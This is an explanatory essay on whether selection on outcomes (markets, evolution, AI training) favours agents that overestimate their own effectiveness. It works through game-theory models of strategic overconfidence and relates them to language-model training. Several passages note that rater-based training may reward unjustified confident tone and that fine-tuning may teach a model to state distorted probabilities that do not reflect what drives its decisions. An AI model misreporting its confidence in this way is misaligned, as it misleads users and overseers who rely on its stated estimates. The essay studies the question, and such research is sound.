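# Does selection on outcomes favour AI systems with mistaken beliefs?

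## Outcome-based selection and mistaken beliefs

Outcome-based selection is any process that keeps or strengthens agents according to the results they achieve, without scoring the beliefs behind those results. Examples include market competition among firms, natural selection among animals, and much of the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Economists have long used such processes to defend the convenient assumption that people and firms act as though they understood their surroundings. The classic defence comes from Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman in the early 1950s. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) summarises their argument that a firm that does not behave like a profit maximiser loses ground to more profitable rivals and eventually disappears. This holds even if no firm tries to maximise anything or knows its own costs. By the same reasoning,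 an agent who misjudges the world should also disappear, because bad judgements lead to choices that lose money.

Alchian's claim was weaker than the one economists later took from him. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that firms survive by making positive profits, even if these are not the maximum possible, and need only do better than their actual competitors, however they reached their decisions. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might well call them foresighted, although they were just lucky. He added that the more uncertain the world, the greater the chance that profits go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful gatherers of facts. Even in Alchian's original argument,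 then, selection on results favours successful behaviour, which need not come from true beliefs.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) later showed that complete markets, where traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event, favour traders with more accurate beliefs, all else equal. The survivors are traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose starting beliefs do not exclude the truth. When some of those claims are missing, the result can fail. Heifetz and his co-authors showed that in almost every strategic interaction, some distortion of a player's view of the payoffs raises that player's real payoff, because opponents respond to it.

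### Indirect evolution

Understanding that reply requires a model in which agents think for themselves but selection acts only on what happens to them. Economists call this indirect evolution. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (1998), Huck and Oechssler credit the idea to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, who proposed it in 1992. In ordinary evolutionary game theory, each player has a fixed action, like an animal with an instinct, whereas in the indirect version players choose rationally given their preferences, and evolution changes those preferences.

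The process therefore runs at two speeds. Sandholm (1998), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, explains that a player can switch strategies quickly, but the mix of preferences in a population shifts only as its members are gradually replaced. Modellers usually assume that behaviour has already settled at each moment of the slower process. Possajennikov (2004), in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games*, separates the two processes in the same way. Both papers concern preferences, but the same approach applies to beliefs.

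*From Teleology to Evolution*, by Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, uses a small trust game to separate the subjective payoff, which drives choice, from the objective payoff, which drives selection. With illustrative numbers, the first player can refuse to trust, which leaves her with 0.5 and the second player with nothing. If she trusts, the second player can share, giving her 1 and himself 0.6, or exploit her, giving her 0 and himself 1. A second player without a conscience exploits her, but one who would feel regret worth 0.5 shares, because his subjective payoff from exploiting is only 0.5, less than the 0.6 he gets from sharing.

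Selection depends on fitness, the real average payoff of agents with a given trait, which does not include the regret. If first players can recognise a conscience, they trust only second players who have one. Those players earn 0.6, while players without a conscience earn 0. If first players cannot tell the two apart, a player without a conscience earns 1 whenever someone trusts him. A false belief could have the same effect as a conscience. A second player who wrongly expects a fine of 0.5 for exploiting makes the same choices as a player with a conscience and has the same fitness.

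### Some terms from game theory

Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, study a simple contest in which two players want the same resource and each can fight or yield. The value a player ends up with is called the payoff. Suppose winning is worth 6, losing or yielding is worth 3, and each player loses 2 if both fight. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 6 and the other gets 3. If both yield, both get 3. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the average payoff is 2.5 after subtracting the 2 lost in the fight.

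A best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. Yielding is the best response to a player who fights, since its payoff is 3 rather than 2.5, and fighting is the best response to a player who yields. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. It is an equilibrium for one player to fight while the other yields, but not for both to yield, because either could gain 3 by fighting.

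An agent has a misspecified model if the hypotheses it is willing to consider leave out the true one. Suppose a gambler assumes that a fair coin lands heads either 60% or 70% of the time. A thousand tosses will persuade him that the figure is 60%, the closer of the two, and more tosses will never bring him to 50%. Misspecification therefore differs from ignorance, which more data can correct. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) adds this kind of error to indirect evolution. Its agents fit a possibly wrong model to their data as well as they can and act on the result, and each model becomes more or less common depending on the real payoffs of the agents who hold it.

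### What overconfidence means

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy separate in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* using a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high, as when a student believes she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty. When researchers ask people for a range that should contain the right answer 90% of the time (for the length of the Nile, say), the ranges contain it less than half the time.

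These errors need not occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores yet think they did better than others. The mistake that matters most in the evolutionary models is own-effectiveness bias, a systematic error about how much one's own actions achieve. Its optimistic form is a kind of overestimation. In these models, a realist is an agent without the bias.

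Overestimation is hard to measure for two reasons. First, the usual method is to ask people how sure they are of each answer, but Moore and Healy point out that this cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is 95% sure of a wrong answer displays both. Second, people who reason well overestimate too. A student who expected to score 5 on a quiz, found it very hard and got 2 has only a rough sense of how she did, so she should estimate something in between, perhaps 3.5. Averaged over a class, this looks like overconfidence, though nobody has reasoned badly. A gap between predicted and actual success on hard tasks is therefore not by itself evidence of a misspecified model.

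### What counts as a belief in an AI system

Researchers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it is at least plausible that such models have degrees of confidence, but they call the evidence inconclusive and warn that the usual experiments may not track those states even if they exist. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use matters most for selection on outcomes, because a belief that doesn't influence what a system does cannot change its outcomes, and so selection cannot act on it.

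In practice, researchers can measure a model's stated estimates and its implied beliefs. A stated estimate is the probability a model gives when asked, for instance, about its chance of completing a task. An implied belief is the belief that would make its choices sensible. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the model stands to win two dollars or lose one, the bet is worth 80 cents on average at a 60% chance. For an agent that cares only about expected money, turning it down makes sense if it believes the chance is below one in three.

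Smolin and Wilder test whether a model's belief can be treated as a hidden number that predicts its responses. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and gave a range of models 16 differently framed questions or decisions about each case. Then they inferred one number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which also produced more contradictions like the refused bet.

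*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports another test. If a stated probability sums up all the information a model has, someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the truth from the model's decision. On medical diagnosis tasks, the decisions did carry extra information, though only a little in the strongest models. So, at least in settings like these, a capable model's stated estimates are fairly good evidence of what guides its choices, though they don't capture it fully.

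The probabilities a system states may well differ from the beliefs its decisions imply. Yamin and colleagues note that fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, may teach it to state systematically distorted probabilities. Those statements need not reflect what governs its decisions. Inferring beliefs from decisions is also uncertain, because the result depends on what one assumes the system is trying to achieve. A medical assistant that asks a patient no follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, just as regret and an imaginary fine led to the same choice in the trust game.

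### How developers train models

Most language models are first trained to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing. At each point the neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage scores the model's probabilities and heavily penalises misplaced certainty, but those probabilities are about how a text continues, not whether the model can finish a job.

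Developers then commonly use human ratings. People compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will like. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent, to push the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This process selects for answers that raters approve of, and raters may approve of a confident tone whether or not the confidence is justified.

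Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs a set of tests. Training then makes attempts like those that passed more likely. In its simplest form, the check returns only a pass or a fail, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model's confidence in it was 95% or 30%.

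Self-play is the most similar of these methods to the economists' games. A system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself and is rewarded according to whether it wins or loses. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. The opponents change as the system does, so its reward depends on how they play as well as on its own skill. The other methods lack this feature by default, but developers can add it by training several agents together.

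### Favoured, tolerated or removed

Someone selling an old car sincerely believes it is worth more than it is. She turns down fair offers and loses some sales, but buyers who can see that she won't lower her price raise their bids. If the better prices outweigh the lost sales, her mistake raises her fitness, and selection favours it. A cook who thinks that a pinch of salt makes water boil sooner would have added the salt anyway, for the taste. The mistake doesn't affect the outcome, so selection doesn't remove it. A courier who believes she can deliver 200 parcels a day when she can manage 120 takes on too many, misses her deadlines and loses the contract to a courier who judges her own capacity more accurately. Selection removes that belief, provided there is a more accurate rival.

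Selection can favour an error in some circumstances and not in others, and in Gannon and Zhang's contest a change in how common the error is can be enough. One player believes she has an 80% chance of winning a fight when the true chance is 50%. If the cost of fighting is 2, she values a fight against a determined opponent at 3.4, which is more than the 3 she would get for yielding, so she always fights. A realist who knows she will fight yields, and the overconfident player gets 6. Her type spreads until such players meet each other so often that the cost of their fights cancels the advantage. On Gannon and Zhang's formula, this happens when they make up between three quarters and six sevenths of the population, depending on how the others settle contests among themselves.

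If the cost of fighting falls to 1, realists fight too, so everyone earns 3.5 and the mistaken belief makes no difference. If the cost rises above 3, even a player certain of winning would do better to yield to a determined opponent. Overconfidence then no longer commits anyone to fighting, so it loses the advantage that commitment gave it. To eliminate overconfident players entirely, Gannon and Zhang had to change the payoffs so that misjudging one's own ability raised the cost of fighting.

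For an AI system, the relevant belief is about its own effectiveness, and whether selection favours a mistaken one may well depend on the kind of training. Does training on outcomes include others who, like the buyers who raise their bids, can detect the mistake and respond to it in the system's favour? If not, does anything in the process remove the mistake, or does it persist from earlier training?

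## Why overestimating one's own effectiveness can raise payoffs

The car seller gains from her mistake only because buyers respond to it. Heifetz and Spiegel (2001), in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, offer a model simple enough to calculate how large such a mistake can become. Members of a large population meet at random in pairs, and in each meeting both players decide how much effort or money to put in. Write x for a player's own action and y for the other player's. Her real payoff is

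(a − by − x)x

The bracket is what she gets for each unit of her action. It starts at a and falls as she does more. The number b, between −1 and 1, sets how much the other player's action also lowers it, or raises it if b is negative. One example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, with no production costs. Then x and y are the firms' outputs, and the bracket is the price, which drops as either firm puts more on the market. The products are identical when b is 1 and don't compete at all when b is 0.

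A player with bias t believes that the value of a is a + t. She thinks each unit of her own action brings in t more than it does, so t is an own-effectiveness bias. It is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and zero for a realist. The whole result depends on each player being able to see the other's bias. Each thinks that only the other has misjudged a. Heifetz and Spiegel assume that optimists dismiss some of their bad results as flukes and so never learn the true value of a.

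### Working out who earns what

A player with bias t picks the x that maximises (a + t − by − x)x. The answer is x = (a + t − by)/2. If the other player has bias s, his best response is y = (a + s − bx)/2. Only one pair of actions satisfies both equations, and in it

x = [2(a + t) − b(a + s)] / (4 − b²)

with t and s swapped for y. A larger bias therefore raises a player's own action and, when b is positive, lowers her opponent's.

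She chooses with the wrong value of a, but what she earns depends on the right one. Her best response makes a + t − by equal to 2x, so the true value of the bracket is x − t, and her real payoff is x(x − t). Written out in full, this is

[2(a + t) − b(a + s)] × [2a − (2 − b²)t − b(a + s)] / (4 − b²)²

Take a = 60 and b = 1. Two realists each produce 20 and earn 20 × 20 = 400. An optimist with a bias of 12 produces 28 against a realist, who cuts back to 16. The optimist earns 28 × 16 = 448, and the realist earns 16 × 16 = 256. Two such optimists each produce 24 and earn 24 × 12 = 288.

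| | Against a realist | Against an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| A realist earns | 400 | 256 |
| An optimist earns | 448 | 288 |

An optimist gets a higher payoff than a realist would against either kind of opponent. On average, optimists get about 48 more than realists when optimists are rare and 32 more when nearly everyone is an optimist, so their share keeps growing. As they spread, the population's average payoff falls from 400 to 288, but they keep spreading because a type's growth depends on getting more than its rivals, not on how much everyone gets.

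### Which bias wins

The bias of 12 in this example is the one to which the population converges. To find it, Heifetz and Spiegel imagine an artificial game in which players choose their own biases, knowing that they will then act on those biases and collect the real payoffs. With a = 60 and b = 1, the best bias against an opponent with bias s is (60 − s)/4. Against a realist that is 15, which earns 450. Against an opponent with a bias of 12 it is 12, and no other number is the best reply to itself. For other values of a and b, the same reasoning gives

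t/a = b² / (4 + 2b − b²)

People don't choose their biases, but selection can still move a population towards a bias of 12. Suppose every bias from −60 up to some large number is present at the start. A bias of 30 earns more than any larger one, whoever the opponent is, so the larger ones die out. Against the opponents that remain, a bias of 7.5 earns more than any smaller one, so the smaller ones die out too. A bias of 13.1 then does better than everything above it, 11.7 does better than everything below it, and the range keeps narrowing towards 12. For the published version of the model, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* that this happens under a broad class of selection processes in which types with higher real payoffs grow faster, as long as the whole range of biases is present at the start. Types could grow by having more children or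 by attracting more imitators. The same mathematics applies if successful types don't multiply but take part in more of the interactions.

The winning bias is 20% of a when b is 1 and about 5% when b is 0.5. It is zero when b is 0, because the other player's action then has no effect on the payoff, and being an optimist brings no advantage to set against its cost. For negative b it rises again, to about 9% at −0.5 and 100% at −1. (Strictly, the model allows b to approach 1 and −1 without reaching them, so the figures at the two ends are limits.)

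When b is negative, optimism raises both players' payoffs. At b = −1 and a = 60, two realists each choose 60 and earn 3,600. Two optimists with the winning bias, also 60, each choose 120 and earn 7,200. When an optimist meets a realist, the realist earns 6,400 and the optimist earns 4,000, which is still more than the 3,600 a realist would have earned in her place. Because fitness is an average over all the opponents a type meets, optimism spreads even though optimists earn less than realists in every mixed pair.

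### Direct and strategic effects

When b is 1, the optimist's extra 48 is the sum of two effects. The direct effect of her mistake is a loss of 64, because she raises her output from 20 to 28, and if her opponent had stayed at 20, the price would have fallen to 12 and she would have earned 336. The strategic effect is a gain of 112, because her opponent cuts his output from 20 to 16, which raises the price by 4 on each of her 28 units.

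Against a realist, a bias of t lowers her payoff by 4t²/9 through the direct effect and raises it by 20t/3 + 2t²/9 through the strategic effect. At a bias of 1, the loss is 0.44 and the gain is 6.89. The loss grows with the square of t, while most of the gain grows only in proportion to t. At a bias of 30, both are 400, so she does only as well as a realist would, and with a larger bias she does worse. Selection therefore favours what Heifetz and Spiegel call "cautious" optimism.

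Small mistakes are cheap in a wide range of games for the same reason. A realist's action is at the top of a hill, where the ground is level, so a small step in either direction hardly changes her height. In mathematical terms, the direct effect vanishes to first order. Her opponent's action is at the top of his hill and usually not of hers. When her bias moves him, her payoff normally changes in proportion to how far he moves. Heifetz and colleagues write the total effect of a slight bias as a sum of two products:

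(effect of own action on own payoff) × (change in own action) + (effect of opponent's action on own payoff) × (change in opponent's action)

The first product is zero at a realist's best response. If the second is not zero, a slight bias in one direction raises the player's real payoff.

### How general the result is

Heifetz and colleagues prove in *What to maximize if you must* that the second product almost never vanishes. Their theorem covers any family of distortions added to a player's true payoff, with a degree that can be positive, negative or zero. Optimism and pessimism about one's own actions form one such family. Altruism and spite, which add or subtract a share of the other player's payoff, form another. The theorem requires several assumptions:

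- Actions vary continuously, as output does, and players settle on actions away from the limits of what they can choose.
- Payoffs and distortions are smooth functions, meaning that one can differentiate them three times and the results are continuous.
- Players reach a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, given how each of them perceives the payoffs, and they can see each other's perceptions.

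For almost every combination of game and distortion, a player then earns more with some nonzero degree of the distortion than with none, if her opponent has none. Also, a population that starts with every degree of the distortion present will not converge to zero distortion under any well-behaved selection process in which higher-earning types grow faster. The proof is for two players, but according to the paper, it carries over to any finite number.

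"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. If finitely many numbers describe a family of games and distortions, the exceptions have zero volume, just as the single value b = 0 has zero length on the line from −1 to 1. The paper extends the result to all smooth games using prevalence, a notion that replaces volume in infinite dimensions. Exceptions that are negligible in this sense can still be very common in life. For example, anyone doing a crossword alone is in a game with b = 0. The theorem does not establish how often agents face such situations.

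The theorem also doesn't determine whether the bias is towards optimism or pessimism, though where slight optimism raises payoffs, slight pessimism normally lowers them. It shows that the population won't settle on having no bias, but not that it will settle on any particular one. The stronger result that the population converges to a single bias needs more assumptions, including that each pair of biases has exactly one equilibrium. Without that assumption, a population may stay mixed, as it does in Gannon and Zhang's contest, where two realists have several possible equilibria.

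The theorem doesn't cover some games. If players have only a few moves to choose from, or their best move is at the limit of what they can choose, a slight bias may not change what they do, and then it doesn't affect their payoffs. Infinitely repeated games usually have a continuous range of equilibria, and the theory can't be used to predict which one a small bias would lead to.

Heifetz and Spiegel point out that a trader in a large competitive market is anonymous and too small to affect prices, so her optimism doesn't change how others behave. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that such markets can favour traders with accurate beliefs.

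### When pessimism wins

Selection favours pessimism in some games. Heifetz and Spiegel find that whether it favours optimism or pessimism depends on two features of the game. The first is whether one player doing more helps or harms the other. The second is whether the other player's best response is to do less, which makes their actions what economists call strategic substitutes, or to do more, which makes them strategic complements.

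| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| A higher action harms the other player | Optimism wins: fishing in shared waters, firms choosing output of similar products | Pessimism wins: arms races |
| A higher action helps the other player | Pessimism wins: contributing to a public good | Optimism wins: firms setting prices for similar products |

If neither player's action affects the other's payoff, or if each player's best action is the same whatever the other does, realism wins.

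Each entry follows from what an optimist's opponent does. A fishing company that overrates its catch sends out more boats, and its rivals, expecting thinner stocks, send fewer, which suits the company. A firm that overrates the benefit of a higher price charges more, its competitor can then afford to charge more too, and both gain. A country that overrates its weapons builds more of them, but its rival responds by building more as well. A country that underrates its weapons builds fewer, and its rival relaxes. (Heifetz and Spiegel's text at one point groups arms races and public goods with the games that favour optimism, but the formulas they give for both put them with pessimism.)

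A garden shared by two neighbours, which is a public good, illustrates the reversal. Suppose each neighbour's payoff is 12T − T²/2 − x²/2, where T is the total hours the two work and x is the hours she works herself. Two realists work 4 hours each and get 56 each. A pessimist who undervalues each of her own hours by 3 works only 2 hours, her realist neighbour works 5, and the pessimist gets 57.5. An optimist who overvalues each of her own hours by 3 works 6 hours, her realist neighbour works only 3, and the optimist gets 49.5. Pessimism therefore spreads here, and it too leaves everyone worse off, because two pessimists work 3 hours each and get only 49.5 each.

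Whether selection is likely to produce overconfidence therefore depends on the game. In the more general formula of Heifetz and colleagues, the direction of the favoured bias depends on the signs of three things: how one player's action affects the other's payoff, how it affects the other's best response, and how the bias changes what a player thinks she would gain by doing a little more. The table takes the sign of the third as given. It is always positive for the optimist in their main example, because she believes that every extra unit brings in t more than it does, and so she always does more.

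### Commitment and biased managers

A realist would get the same response as the optimist if she could convince her opponent that she was going to produce 28, but he has no reason to believe her. Once he has cut back to 16, her best choice is to break her word and produce 22, which earns her 484. The optimist isn't tempted to do this, because she thinks a is 72, and if it were, 28 would be the best response to 16. Heifetz and colleagues trace the idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 discussed how a decision rule can act as a commitment.

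An owner who estimates a correctly can get this advantage by hiring a manager who overestimates it, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose each of the two firms can hire either a realist or an optimist with a bias of 12. An owner who cares only about profit earns more with the optimist whichever type the other firm hires, making 448 rather than 400 against a realist and 288 rather than 256 against an optimist. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both owners hire optimists and earn 288 each, when they would each have earned 400 with realists.

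Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, find the same pattern in financial trading. In their model of two informed speculators, an overconfident trader can earn a higher expected profit than his rational opponent, and more than he would earn if he were rational. They compare his overconfidence to a commitment in a Cournot duopoly. Under some conditions, two investment funds choosing managers face a prisoner's dilemma, and both hire overconfident ones.

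Heifetz and colleagues conclude from the theorem in *What to maximize if you must* that, in almost every game that meets its assumptions, a player can gain by delegating to someone whose preferences differ from her own. The mathematics is the same as in the evolutionary model, where the mistake spreads without anyone intending it, but an owner chooses her manager's mistake deliberately. Like the optimist's own mistake, the manager's helps only if rivals know whom they are facing.

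### When overconfidence leads to less effort

Overestimating your own effectiveness can make you do less. For example, a student who is sure she'll pass may stop revising. In such cases, optimism doesn't lead to the aggressive play on which the duopoly example relies. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) analyses competitions in which overconfidence can have this effect. In a Tullock contest, players spend effort to win a prize. In the simplest version, each player's chance of winning is her share of the total effort, much as a raffle entrant's chance is her share of the tickets. An overconfident player thinks that each unit of her effort counts for λ units, where λ is more than 1.

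Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs 1. If n players share the same overconfidence, each spends

100λ(n − 1) / (λ + n − 1)²

Two realists spend 25 each, but two players who both think their effort counts double spend only 22.2 each. At equal effort, each of them thinks she has a two-thirds chance of winning, and a little more effort seems to raise that chance less than it would raise an even chance. More overconfidence always reduces effort when there are two players, but it can increase effort when there are more. Five realists spend 16 each, while five players who think their effort counts double spend 22.2 each, because each still expects to lose and sees plenty of room to improve her chances. In general, more overconfidence raises effort as long as λ is below n − 1 and lowers it after that.

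Overconfidence about costs works differently, because a player who underestimates her cost of effort has a reason to increase her effort whatever its current level. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, find that moderate overconfidence of this kind can improve a player's results relative to an unbiased opponent, and can even give her an absolute advantage. The table uses the simple contest just described to compare the two mistakes when one of the two players is mistaken and the other is a realist.

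| Mistake | Her effort | Realist's effort | Her chance of winning | Her real payoff | Realist's real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Thinks her effort counts double | 22.8 | 25.0 | 47.8% | 24.95 | 27.3 |
| Thinks effort costs 0.8 instead of 1 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 55.6% | 24.7 | 19.8 |

A player who underestimates her costs beats her opponent more than half the time and earns more than he does, while a player who overestimates her impact falls behind her opponent. Neither kind of biased player earns more than the 25 she would have earned as a realist, which seems surprising given that the theorem covers almost every game.

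This is because an even contest between two players is one of the exceptions. If she spends x, a realist's best response is to spend 10√x − x, which is largest when x is 25. She spends 25 at the realists' equilibrium, so a slight change in her effort there hardly changes his, and the strategic effect vanishes along with the direct effect. Her real payoff against a realist is also 10√x − x, so any bias that moves her away from 25 lowers that payoff.

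In an uneven contest this coincidence disappears, and her mistake can raise her own payoff. Suppose the opponent's effort actually costs 2 per unit and hers costs 1. If she knows her true cost, she exerts 22.2 units of effort and earns 44.4. If she thinks her effort costs 0.8 per unit, she exerts 25.5 units, he cuts his effort from 11.1 units to 10.2, and she earns 45.9.

A larger number of players has a similar effect, and it can make overestimating her own impact benefit a player. If one of five players thinks her effort counts double and the rest are realists, she spends 24.9 instead of 16, and the others each cut back to 14.4. Her real payoff rises from 4 to about 5.3, while theirs falls to about 3.1. If all five make the same mistake, they spend a total of 111 on a prize worth 100, and each loses 2.2 on average. A single realist among four such players would spend very little and roughly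 break even. A bias this strong could therefore spread when rare, but it couldn't completely displace realists.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris calculate that, among equally able players, overconfident ones work harder than realists as long as λ is below (n − 1)², where n is the number of players. With five players that limit is 16. With two it is 1, so any overconfidence makes a player work less than her realist opponent. Enough moderately overconfident players can also drive realists out of a contest. When their overconfidence is extreme, they work less, and it becomes worthwhile for realists to return.

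The effect also depends on the type of competition. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, also study tournaments in which each player's output is her effort multiplied by her ability, plus or minus some luck, and the higher output wins. A moderately overconfident player works harder than an equally able realist and wins more than half the time, but a very overconfident player works less and wins less than half the time. As her confidence grows without limit, her effort and her real payoff both approach zero. Winning more often does not necessarily mean earning more, because effort reduces the payoff, and Santos-Pinto and Sekeris caution that results about relative effort do not show who is better off.

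Santos-Pinto and Sekeris model overconfidence as a mistake about one's chances of success. They argue that people such as political leaders, entrepreneurs and managers seldom overestimate the prize or underestimate the work required, but do overrate their chances. If their model is right, overconfident people will sometimes try harder and sometimes make less effort, depending on how many rivals they have and how far ahead they believe they are. Players in Gannon and Zhang's contest could not adjust their effort in this way, because they could only fight or yield. When effort can vary, predicting whether an overconfident agent will try harder also requires knowing how much it believes a little more effort would improve its chances.

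## When selection removes the mistake

The duopoly optimist with a bias of 12 earns more than a realist because her opponent sees the bias and cuts his output from 20 to 16. Suppose instead that she is the only optimist in a large population of realists, and nobody can tell she is one. Her opponent expects another realist, so he produces 20. She thinks a is 72 when it is 60, so she produces (72 − 20)/2 = 26. The price is 14 and she earns 364, less than the 400 a realist would have earned in her place.

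That loss of 36 doesn't depend on who else is in the population. A bias of t that opponents can't respond to raises a firm's output by t/2 above the most profitable level and costs the firm t²/4, whatever its opponents produce on average. If everyone had a hidden bias of 12, each firm would produce 24 and earn 288. A single realist among them would produce 18 and earn 324, again 36 more. Realists would therefore spread, and the average payoff would rise back towards 400.

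The same reasoning applies well beyond the duopoly. Opponents who can't tell types apart can't treat them differently, so every type faces the same mix of opponents' actions. An agent who knows that mix and judges payoffs correctly will choose the best action against it. A biased agent can at most tie, if her mistake still leads her to an equally good action.

*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) proves a result of this kind for preferences. When players can't observe one another's preferences, a population whose members each care only about their own material payoffs is locally stable in essentially any standard setting, meaning a small group of newcomers with other preferences can't displace it. In many settings it is also globally stable, so even populations that start far from it end up there.

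Heifetz and Spiegel cite a similar finding from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences*, published in its final form in 2007. If preferences are hidden, everyone in a stable population plays a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Acemoglu and Yildiz's *Evolution of Perceptions and Play* (2001) summarises the result for visible preferences: any stable outcome gives players the average payoff of the most efficient strategy, so they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Visible optimists in the duopoly end up with only 288 each because Heifetz and Spiegel's model includes no preferences except those that come from misjudging a.

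Ok and Vega-Redondo's result requires society to split into a large number of groups, and the duopoly suggests why. The hidden optimist earns only 364, but she lowers her opponent's payoff from 400 to 280. She would win if selection depended only on how the two of them did, but in a large population she is compared mostly with realists in other pairs, who still earn 400. So a hidden mistake can spread if selection rewards relative results within a small group and the mistake hurts rivals more than the agent who makes it.

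Selection removes the mistake only if matching is also random. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) study hidden preferences in populations where similar agents are more likely to meet. They find that selection favours a mixture of self-interest and a wish to do whatever would work best if everyone did it. In the duopoly, a pessimist with a bias of −15 produces 15 if she expects her opponent to do the same, and two such pessimists earn 450 each. If pessimists met only one another, they would earn more than realists even though nobody could see their bias.

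### When opponents sometimes see the bias

Suppose that in a share v of matches the players see each other's biases, and in the rest neither sees anything. Take a rare optimist among realists, with b = 1, who knows which kind of match she is in. On average, her payoff exceeds a realist's by

v(60t − 2t²)/9 − (1 − v)t²/4

The first term is her gain when her opponent sees the bias, and the second is her loss when he doesn't. A bias of 12 gives her a net gain only if v is above 3/7, or about 43%. Smaller biases do so at lower values of v. When t is close to zero, the squared terms are negligible and the remaining term, 60vt/9, is positive for any v above zero. Some small bias therefore always gives her a net gain, and the best bias is 120v/(9 − v).

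| Share of matches in which players see biases | Best bias for a rare optimist | Her gain over realists | Gain from a bias of 12 | Bias to which the population converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 50 | 48 | 12 |
| 50% | 7.06 | 11.8 | 6 | 6.32 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.45 | −27.6 | 1.32 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −36 | 0 |

The values in the last column come from a formula that Heifetz and Spiegel prove, which is 120v/(9 + v) when b = 1. They are lower than the best bias for a rare optimist because optimism helps less when opponents are optimists too. If an optimist doesn't know whether her opponent can see her bias, the figures change (at 10% visibility the best bias is about 1), but a small bias still helps.

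The advantage at low visibility is tiny, though. At 10% visibility, the best possible bias adds 0.45 to a payoff of 400, or about 0.1%. In a model with an infinite population and no luck, any advantage is enough for selection to favour the bias. Where luck moves payoffs by much more than 0.1%, selection would favour such a bias very slowly, if at all.

Selection removes less of the bias when observation is imprecise than when it is only occasional. Heifetz and colleagues consider players who always observe each other's bias, but with a random error up to some limit. They report that the population still converges to the same bias as under perfect visibility, which is 12 in the example.

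Opponents may not need to see a belief if they can see the behaviour it produces. Suppose the two firms meet repeatedly, and each responds to what the other produced last time. In the first round the optimist, whose bias is hidden, produces 26 to the realist's 20 and earns 364. In the second, the realist cuts his output to 17 and she earns 442. After a few more rounds they produce close to 28 and 16, the same outputs as when he knew about her bias from the start. Heifetz and Spiegel offer this as one defence of their assumption that players recognise each other's types.

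### When agents need not act on their beliefs

Acemoglu and Yildiz question a different assumption, that agents always act on their beliefs. Their main example is a game in which each player has two moves. The table adds names for illustration, and the first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player guards | Second player trusts |
|---|---|---|
| First player shares | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
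| First player grabs | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Grabbing always earns the first player 1 more than sharing, so the second player guards and they get 1 each. Suppose the first player wrongly believes that sharing brings her 2 more than it really does. She then shares, and the second player, expecting this, trusts her, so they get 2 each. She has only two moves, so she can't deviate slightly, as the duopoly optimist can. If the second player doesn't see her mistake, he guards and she gets 0. When her type is rare, she therefore does better than a player without the mistake only if he sees it more than half the time.

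Selection may also act on whether agents follow their beliefs. A first player who has the same visible mistake but grabs anyway earns 3. Players like her spread until the mistake no longer reliably signals sharing, and the second player goes back to guarding. The duopoly equivalent is a firm that looks like an optimist but produces 22 instead of 28 once its opponent has cut back.

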